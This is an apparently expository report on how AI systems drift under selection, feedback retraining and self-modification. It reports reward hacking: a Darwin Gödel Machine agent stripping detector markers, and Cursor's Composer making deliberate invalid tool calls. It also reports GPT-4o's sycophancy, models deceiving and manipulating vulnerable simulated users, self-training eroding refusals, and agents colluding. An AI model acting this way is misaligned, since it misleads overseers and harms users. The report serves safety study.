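Lo and Zhao measure time only in generations. In their comparison with AI, a generation is one cycle of improving a model or agent, but they don't say how long a cycle lasts. The clock times below are their results multiplied by three possible cycle lengths and are not in their paper.

| Mechanism | At one hour a cycle | At one day a cycle | At three months a cycle |
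|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 6 days | 4.8 months | 36 years |
| Inherited learning | 22 hours | 22 days | 5.5 years |
| Inherited learning and search | 6 hours | 6 days | 1.6 years |

Adaptation is about 23 times faster with search than with selection alone, and shortening the cycle from three months to one hour makes it about 2,200 times faster.

The outer and inner loops can each use either Darwinian evolution or a faster mechanism. A developer who begins work on a new version from the old version's weights is using inherited learning in the outer loop. If a platform gives more work to successful agents whose behaviour is fixed, the inner loop is using selection alone. A system that learns during use and shares the results gets both speed-ups, because its cycle is short and it doesn't have to wait for a rare variant to spread.

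The table also assumes that a cycle lasts equally long under each mechanism. Extra variants lengthen the cycle if a system tests them one after another, but may not if it tests them in parallel. Lo and Zhao show that when testing is sequential, the number of variants that takes the least time also takes the least computation.

### Learning towards the wrong target

So far the evaluator has had the correct target, p_new. In Theorem 5, Lo and Zhao replace it with a wrong one, p̃. The agent's variants and its learning now move toward p̃, and the evaluator keeps whichever variant is closest to it. The real environment still determines which agents have offspring, and the adapted lineage still behaves according to p_new.

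The theorem has three parts:

- Measured against p̃, the agent's regret falls at −2 ln(1−λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ), the same rate as with a correct target.
- Its real regret stops falling towards zero and settles at R(p̃), the regret of behaving as the wrong target demands.
- The regret of the whole population does eventually go to zero, because the adapted lineage outgrows the agents, but only at the rate 2R(p̃).

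Adding variants raises the rate in the first part but does not reduce the error in the second. The agent reaches the wrong behaviour sooner, and anyone watching only the evaluator's scores sees steady improvement. Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying agents. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that a detector needed to catch fabricated tool use.

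The correction is slowest when the error is small. If the wrong target p̃ in the numerical example is 0.55 instead of 0.6, a value made up for illustration, the agents come close to it in about six generations. They then lose only 0.005 in growth, far less than the 0.081 they lost before adapting. The adapted lineage's advantage is now so small that it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to one half of the population. That takes 75 days if a generation lasts one hour and 450 years if it lasts three months.

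If p̃ is 0.3, the agents move away from the right behaviour, and their real regret more than doubles to 0.19 while their scores improve. The adapted lineage would then make up half the population in about 50 generations, or two days if each generation takes an hour. So selection corrects large errors fairly quickly but may leave small ones in place for a very long time. That is tolerable if errors that slow growth only slightly also do little harm, but a behaviour that rarely affects an agent's success can still do great damage when it occurs.

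The correction also requires that a lineage with the right behaviour survives. A company that sends every update to all of its instances at once might have none left. If the company uses the evaluator's scores to decide what to copy, real outcomes don't affect the decision, so nothing counteracts the wrong target.

Even with these conditions in place, selection corrects behaviour only towards what the environment rewards. In the model, an "adapted" lineage is one that grows fast in the new environment, whether or not it is honest or safe or does what people want. If customers keep the coding agents that finish quickly, and customers don't notice when agents skip safety tests, the agents that skip tests are the adapted lineage, and selection on real outcomes will spread them.

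Lo and Zhao also keep λ, ρ and the number of variants fixed, so a system in their model never becomes better at improving itself. They expect that this kind of feedback could make adaptation even faster and harder to control, but they leave it to later work. In contrast, their assumption that every step heads for its target makes adaptation too fast in the model, since real modifications often make a system worse. The generation counts are therefore poor forecasts for any real AI system. The comparison between mechanisms should be more reliable, at least where the learning signal points in a consistent direction.

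### Finishing a task or keeping a rule

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the same mathematics to an agent that must choose between completing its task and following a rule. For example, an assistant might receive an urgent request for a confidential document. The environment rewards sending the document in some generations and withholding it in others, and agents that make the unrewarded choice leave no copies.

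As before, the fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the two behaviours in proportion to how often each is rewarded. If the environment rewards breaking the rule to complete the task 80% of the time and keeping the rule the other 20%, then 80% of the lineage's members complete the task and 20% keep the rule. Members are rewarded 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% if they all completed the task, but the lineage survives when keeping the rule is rewarded. If people never reward breaking the rule, the fastest-growing lineage has no rule-breakers.

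Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. One always completes the task. It does best in a sandbox, a training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is finished, but its lineage dies out the first time the outside world rewards following the rule.

Another agent gives fixed weights to the task and the rule. If the value of the task has any weight, a large enough value will outweigh any rule. In the numerical example, Brennan and colleagues chose the weights that best fit human judgments, but the agent still broke one rule more than half the time once the value of the task passed 3.4. The agent had encountered values up to 3, and people did not reward breaking that rule at any value.

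The remaining agent learns from experience. It counts how often people rewarded the task in each situation and completes the task about that often. Its choices don't depend on how valuable the task is, so no one can influence it by raising that value. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning "socialization" when the rewards come from people.

Later training can undo socialization. Suppose the agent has met a situation n_H times, with people rewarding it each time for keeping the rule, and then enters a sandbox that always rewards breaking it. The agent needs about n_H sandbox rounds before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but its first violation typically comes after about √(2 n_H ln 2) rounds. After 1,000 rounds of socialization, it would take about 1,000 sandbox rounds to reach that halfway point, but a first violation is more likely than not within 37.

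The square root appears because small risks add up over many rounds. After n sandbox rounds, the chance of a violation in the next decision is about n/n_H, but the expected number of violations so far is about n²/(2n_H). The risks add up faster when many instances run at once. If 100 instances make the same kind of decision in each round, the first violation is likely within about 4 rounds instead of 37. A system may therefore need far more human training to prevent every violation than to keep violations uncommon.

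These results assume an agent that weights old and new experience equally. If each new experience instead moves the agent a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, its tendency reverses within 7 sandbox rounds, however long people trained it beforehand. Such an agent also recovers quickly when people start rewarding it again. In a system that learns this way during use, recent experience matters more than the length of the original training, and good conduct lasts only while the environment rewards it.

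A developer could instead forbid the action outright, so that no experience can change the agent's choice. In the model, this guarantees no violations, but the lineage can die out if the developer has misjudged what people want. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, the lineage dies out after 20 encounters on average, because unrewarded agents leave no copies. If agents that refuse can still leave some copies, always refusing may be the best policy even when people occasionally reward the action.

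Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict which action people would reward, and then put them in a sandbox. A network that kept training on its whole history broke rules with a probability of 0.12 after about 21 sandbox rounds per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke them with a probability above 0.97 after 3.5 rounds. But keeping the history also preserves bad habits. When the sandbox came first, the network with a full history still broke rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of human rewards, while a network without it fell below that level within about 30 generations. Brennan and colleagues propose repeating the experiment on an open-weight language model.

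## Retraining on user feedback: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Cursor's frequent updates

In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent follows the rules if people reward it for following them. Users of real products reward an AI system in cruder ways, by pressing a thumbs-up button, coming back the next day or accepting a suggested line of code. This feedback is free and arrives constantly, so a developer who trains on it has a reason to release new versions more often. In the year to April 2025, OpenAI made a major update to ChatGPT's default model about every ten weeks, and Meta updated its character chatbots roughly once a month. The code editor Cursor has released new weights every few hours. All three companies run an outer loop, because they train a version and then release it, but Cursor's cycle is nearly as short as the one-hour inner loop imagined earlier.

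### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), three days later. The company had begun releasing an update to the model on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version showed what AI researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

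By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first patch came about three and a half days after the release began, and the rollback was complete about five days after the release began.

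OpenAI post-trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score answers for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April version, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

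Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs data, and he thought any use of such data was risky. But in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training its models. The ratings may have entered the reward more directly this time.

### What the tests missed

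OpenAI's release checks for the update included automated tests of the model's behaviour, which generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version liked it. None of the checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's written standards for the model discouraged it.

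Some of the expert testers, who talk to each version before release, reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose to rely on its metrics rather than the testers' impressions.

In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a less forgiving account of these events. Engineers had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. According to three employees, the team opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but by the newspaper's account, at least some staff had named the problem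 before the release.

An A/B test can also end too early to detect a real improvement. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that this can happen because people change how they use a chatbot as they find out what it does well. If users have learned that a model is bad at some task, they stop asking for it, and a better model has no measured effect until they try again. A short test could miss harms for the same reason. If a warmer model gradually leads people to bring it their personal troubles, the test will mostly measure how much they enjoyed the answers.

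OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, to give more weight to expert testers, and to offer some versions to volunteers first. It also said problems such as deception, hallucination and bad personality traits could now block a release. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI was still trying to improve on much the same measure that HH had done well on.

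### What happens when a model learns to be liked

OpenAI has not published figures on how much the thumbs signal contributed. Meta ran a cleaner experiment on a similar signal, the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a separate model to predict which answers would get one, and then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted.

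| Weight on predicted hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in hearts from live users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The chatbot's tone became bubblier as the weight on hearts rose. Its helpfulness scores fell more at the higher of the two weights, while its safety scores fell by similar amounts at both. Safety scores fell partly because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal, so the predictor marked down even correct refusals. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot also learned to end with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

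Training of this kind can also make a model worse by the company's own measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last eight came after the public launch, and Meta compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test. All but one of these eight increased how much people used the chatbots.

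Version 12 was the exception. The reward model used in training scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In live use, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to raise its reward model scores in ways that didn't please people. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions did better, but three versions are weak evidence for that threshold.

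Meta could detect this failure because version 12 did badly on engagement, which was what Meta wanted. OpenAI ran a similar test, and it counted in HH's favour because HH did well on engagement.

### One cycle at Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code, and its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions.

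In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1−p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model does best by staying silent when it is less confident than that.

The method requires data from the current model, so each time training changes the weights, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is about 25 to 33 million requests per cycle. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not describe any test between one checkpoint and the next.

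The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. This is a benefit to users, and acceptance is a hard signal to misread because a programmer can usually see whether a suggestion is the edit they wanted.

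Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026, one cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns their reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights.
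4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regressions, it releases the checkpoint.

In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also responded 10.3% faster.

### How Composer exploited its reward

Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. One was to deliberately make invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid calls, so training never penalised them. Training did penalise failed attempts with valid calls, which made those attempts less likely and invalid calls a larger share of Composer's behaviour. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

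In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. This looked more like good behaviour, since a careful programmer also asks questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of replies that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor saw the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

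Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the system that collects data and computes rewards may have a flaw. But they argue that live training also makes exploits easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will complain, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. In its May 2026 announcement *Composer 2.5*, Cursor reported unexpected reward hacking of this kind in simulated training on artificial coding tasks.

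Their argument holds where users can see the failure and dislike it. Programmers will notice an agent that keeps asking questions and never edits a file, although Cursor says it found the missing edits through monitoring. Many ChatGPT users did not object to flattery, and their approval helped train the model to flatter.

Composer's automated tests are a release check, but Cursor has to repeat them several times a day. One update every five hours would mean 432 updates in 90 days. If, for illustration, each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a harmful change that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such change in 90 days would be 35%, compared with 0.1% for a company that releases a single update in that time.

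Repeated use can also make a test less reliable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies loops that keep whichever candidates score best on a fixed set of questions. Some candidates score best by luck, so the measured gain overstates the real one. After 19 rounds, it was too high by an average of 1.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the number of questions. Cursor uses its tests to reject bad checkpoints rather than to pick the best of many, which should make the distortion smaller. Cursor could measure the distortion with a separate set of questions that it doesn't use to decide what to release.

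### Noticing a bad version and going back

| Product | Time between versions | People or requests reached | Bad versions released before a fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About ten weeks | Up to 500 million people a week | One | New system prompt, then the March version |
| Meta's characters | About a month | Part of an audience of millions | One | A limit on reward-model scores |
| Composer | As little as five hours | Unknown | Unknown | A corrected reward |
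| Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 25 to 33 million requests | No exploit reported | None |

OpenAI responded well within one cycle of its outer loop. If Cursor took the same three and a half days to respond to a problem, Composer could go through about 17 more checkpoints and Tab more than 40. But each of Cursor's updates is small, whereas OpenAI's delivered months of changes to everyone in two days. Cursor also usually receives a programmer's reaction within an hour, so it could respond sooner.

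Small updates can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose that Composer's editing rate falls by 1% with each checkpoint, and that the tests can't distinguish a 1% fall from noise. Each checkpoint passes when Cursor compares it with the previous one, but after 20 checkpoints, or about four days, the rate is down by 18%. Cursor would catch this sooner by comparing each checkpoint with a fixed version from weeks earlier.

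Gradual change also makes rollback less useful. If each version in a long series is slightly worse than the one before, there may be no last good version to restore, and going back far enough also discards real improvements. Cursor describes fixing both of Composer's exploits by improving the reward and continuing training. This works if the bad behavior is still easy to train away, but it takes longer than restoring old weights, and people use the faulty version in the meantime.

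Even OpenAI, with months between versions, had no good version to restore. Within days, it replaced the worst version with one from late March that employees called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted publicly that the last couple of updates had been too flattering.

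A rollback also doesn't undo what has already happened to users. The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases don't show how much any particular version contributed. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and restoring old weights does not by itself erase that memory.

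### When choosing between versions causes the problem

In the examples so far, the outer loop failed by letting a bad version through. It can also give the model an incentive that training alone would not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with very small learning systems.

Some algorithms can change their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its readers or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. One way to discourage the second strategy is to train the recommender only on its immediate reward, which doesn't increase when readers become more predictable later.

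One of their tests is a game in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move. If it defects, it earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 points per round, and always defecting loses half a point per round. A short-sighted learner should still defect, so cooperation is the sign of trouble. It means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

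Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many of them in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and at regular intervals replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This selection step, which they call the "outer loop" as in meta-learning, resembles a company comparing versions and keeping the best. The reward stayed the same and each learner was still short-sighted, but large populations now often learned to cooperate. A learner that happened to cooperate a lot usually benefited from its own earlier cooperation, so it scored better than the defectors and the selection step copied it.

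Cooperation became more common in larger populations and when selection happened more often. The researchers mostly prevented it by moving the learners between copies of the game after every move, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner.

They also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both readers' interests and which readers stayed. Selection made its predictions more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The readership also shifted faster, typically until only one type of reader was left. Moving the recommenders between groups of readers did not work well in this simulation.

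Companies have built systems with the same structure. Nie and colleagues train Meta's chatbots on one reply at a time, then judge each version by how much people use it over a week. Scoring single replies gives a chatbot little credit for making people more attached to it, but a week-long test can reward that. OpenAI's choice of HH, which people came back to more often, fits this pattern. The effect is probably weak when a company compares only a few versions, and it should grow if companies automate the process and compare hundreds.

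The experiment is evidence against the idea that the outer loop is always safer, but it doesn't show that a short-sighted learner is safe without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, another short-sighted method, settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time with no selection step. It had learned to associate cooperation with high reward, because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before.

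Later work with language models supports parts of this picture. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), AI agents designed methods for finding patterns in DNA, and a small, easy test stood in for a much larger benchmark. From a pool of methods that agents had each produced in a single attempt, the researchers chose the one that scored best on the small test. The more methods they chose from, the worse the winner did on the full benchmark, because a larger sample was more likely to include a method that exploited the small test. In a pool without such methods, choosing from a larger sample helped. So selection can go wrong without repeated training, much as Lo and Zhao's theorem about a wrong target would suggest.

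Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested repeated training without competition between learners. They had a small language model talk to simulated users, retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model told users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraged those who wanted to take drugs. In one experiment, only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, and the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating the others properly.

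The simulated users were language models, and descriptions of their personalities gave the chatbot clues about who was gullible, so gullible real users might be harder to identify. But the result suggests why an average over all users is a poor safeguard. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into each round of training, the models scored better on those tests but still manipulated users almost as much.

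## Experiments with agents that change their own weights, memory or code

Even at Cursor, training and release are separate steps, but researchers have built agents that change as they work by adjusting their own weights, adding to a memory, writing new tools or editing their own code. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a system that starts out safe stays safe as it learns, though most are small and use models weaker than the best ones on sale in late 2026.

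### What companies had released by December 2026

By December 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change while people use it. A technology lawyer wrote in Mint that year that such a release was only a matter of time, and guessed that only safety concerns were holding companies back. Another likely reason is that models still tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones.

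Persistent memory is already in ordinary products. ChatGPT and Claude both keep memories of their users, as Transformer explains. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run several subagents on one task, all of which read the same file, CLAUDE.md. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, treats that file as an early example of memory that instances share.

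Some companies are moving towards models that learn by changing their weights. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees whose customers include Nvidia. A customer connects an open-weight model to its own software and collects feedback on the model's work. Trajectory's platform then uses the feedback to retrain the model automatically. The founders insist that people stay in control of the training. If a person approves each retrained model before anyone uses it, the customer is still selecting between model versions, but faster. Without that approval, retrained models go into use with no check before release.

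Google is working on a model that alternates between "wake" and "sleep", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into its long-term weights and then trains on examples it generates. Two Google researchers presented the method as research in October 2026, and people set the rules of training.

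### How SEAL updates its own weights

One of the clearest examples is SEAL, built by researchers at MIT. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program uses this list to adjust the model's weights. The updated model must then answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

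The model also learns to write better notes, called self-edits. It writes five sets for each passage, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each set. They find which copy answers the most questions correctly, then train the model to write notes more like the ones that copy was trained on.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its own notes raised the score to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after two rounds of learning to write them. Training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave 46.3%.

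SEAL's best-known result comes from grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. In its self-edits for these puzzles, the model chose from ready-made options, such as flipping the examples to make more of them, and set how strongly to adjust the weights, but wrote no notes.

The model had only a billion weights and most of the puzzles were too hard for it, so Zweiger and colleagues picked 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, all of which it could solve with the best settings people had found. It solved none of the test puzzles just by reading the examples. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before it was trained to choose them and 72.5% afterwards, compared with 100% for the best settings people had found.

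The model made five attempts at each of eight puzzles and succeeded in 29 of the 40 attempts, or 72.5%. Mint incorrectly reported this as solving over 70% of the puzzles. The result shows that a small model can learn to choose useful updates when they exist, but it is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier passages, though its performance never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward did not depend on whether the model kept old knowledge. Google's sleep method puts new information into previously unused weights, and in a translation test the model lost almost none of its ability in languages it had learned earlier.

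Trying out one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow for training but very fast compared with a release cycle of months. The bigger obstacle to using SEAL in a product is that every passage needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions. It would then write both the self-edits and the questions used to score them, and bad questions could give it the kind of wrong target that Lo and Zhao describe.

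Stronger models seem to be better at changing their own weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) is a follow-up in which the model also designs the format of its self-edits. The researchers had to replace Qwen2.5-7B because older Qwen models often produced nothing usable. In the November 2026 preprint on a model that edits its own weights directly, the 27-billion-weight model submitted three edits in eight sessions and withdrew the other five. The Rio Times reports that three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.

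### How self-training weakens refusals

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its knowledge of maths or programming, so an update that makes it better at coding can also change how it responds to a dangerous request. If the reward counts only correct answers, nothing in the training reverses that change. Zweiger and colleagues measured how much SEAL forgot about earlier passages, but not whether it became less safe. A model could also forget its safety training, since it learned that earlier too.

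Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this loss in self-improving systems built by other researchers. These included Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them, and AgentGen, which creates its own planning tasks and runs on a model with 70 billion weights. Every model they tested scored lower on safety after training itself. When they trained two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps and tested them every ten, safety declined gradually.

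The training data contained no openly harmful text. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow, because developers usually add it late, and that later training easily undoes it. Some of the Absolute Zero models were base models, which have had little training in how to treat users, so they had less safety training to lose than a finished product does.

SEAgent, which operates a computer, chose its own practice tasks based on its recent failures. After this practice, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had avoided.

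### Memory, tools and workflow

An agent can become less safe even if its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spend three rounds repairing ordinary software and summarising the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without its saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other 25% of requests made with the saved strategies ended in neither a refusal nor a success.

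The strategies came from repairing software, so their large effect on refusals is surprising. Perhaps a context full of advice on finishing coding tasks makes a harmful request look like one more coding task. In that case, any long text about coding might have the same effect, even if the agent had not learned it from experience.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 false histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and the ratings they earned, followed by a new request. One medical agent offered a person who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. None of the models did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to encourage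 this behavior, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in real use.

The researchers also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, and gave it ten test requests after every ten conversations. It behaved safely until conversation 60, when its safety collapsed. According to its records, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Little can be concluded from the timing, because this was one simulated history with few test requests, but the experiment shows that one rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent behave unsafely.

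Agents also write small programs and save them as tools for later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, such as unpacking a harmless archive and then one that might contain a dangerous file path. On average, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time, because the saved tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. When agents could adopt public software with hidden malicious code, the most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time, rising to 69% when it was told to check the software's safety first. These tests show carelessness at one step more than drift over time, but a flaw in a saved tool can affect every later task that uses it.

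The last test was of the workflow, the sequence of steps an agent follows. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the workflow that was best at coding. It started with a single step that wrote an answer, and arrived at a workflow that wrote three answers and picked from them. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests before the search and 5.6% after it. None of the steps looked dangerous, but the picking step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

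| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7 billion) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

To fix the weights, Shao and colleagues ran a short extra round of safety training. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety in the selection step. All three fixes helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

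These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026) finds that attacks succeed much less often when researchers remove an agent's evolved memory, and that agents remain vulnerable with a more realistic memory system. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) has a cleaner design than the experiments with false histories, because its household agents keep the same weights and build up memories only from harmless tasks. The researchers compare how often attacks succeed before and after the agents build up these memories.

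### From one agent to a group

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether bad habits pass between agents as well as grow within one. It begins with single agents solving maths problems. An agent lost 0.7 points if it used a coding tool and 0.2 if it reasoned without one. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improves the expected score on a hard problem if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem it has to raise that chance by about 42 points, so skipping the tool is usually sensible.

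The researchers trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately, one with DPO and the other with GRPO. DPO teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO compares the scores of several attempts at the same problem. The agents then worked through easy problems, with a record of their results in the context, before the researchers tested them on hard ones.

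| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, start | Accuracy, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The trained copies were at first more accurate than the original but ended up less accurate. Accuracy fluctuated between rounds, so the exact losses are uncertain, but tool use clearly fell in the Qwen models. The agents had learned a habit that suited easy problems and applied it to hard ones. This is a failure of learning during use, but it is very different from developing a hostile goal.

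To test whether collusion spreads between agents, Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game for three rounds. In each round, every agent chose whether to collude, and afterwards they all saw each other's choices. Colluding raised an agent's capital by 20% if enough agents colluded and cut it by 20% if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had.

Since the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent gains on average by colluding if collusion succeeds more than half the time. The middle column below is a calculation that is not in the paper. It assumes that the other seven agents decide independently, each with the same probability of colluding.

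| Colluders needed | How likely each other agent must be to collude before it pays | What happened over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 9% | Collusion rose |
| 4 of 8 | 36% | Collusion rose |
| 6 of 8 | 64% | Collusion fell |
| 8 of 8 | 91% | Collusion fell |

Training against collusion reduced it at first. When four colluders were enough for collusion to succeed, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. But collusion then rose in all of these groups. In one game among GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some of the cautious agents switched to colluding after seeing that it had succeeded in the first round.

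In the simple growth rule, a variant has the same advantage however rare it is. In this game, collusion succeeds only when enough agents collude, so one deviant agent among thousands would fail. However, instances of one model share the same weights and tend to behave alike, so enough of them could start colluding at the same time for it to succeed.

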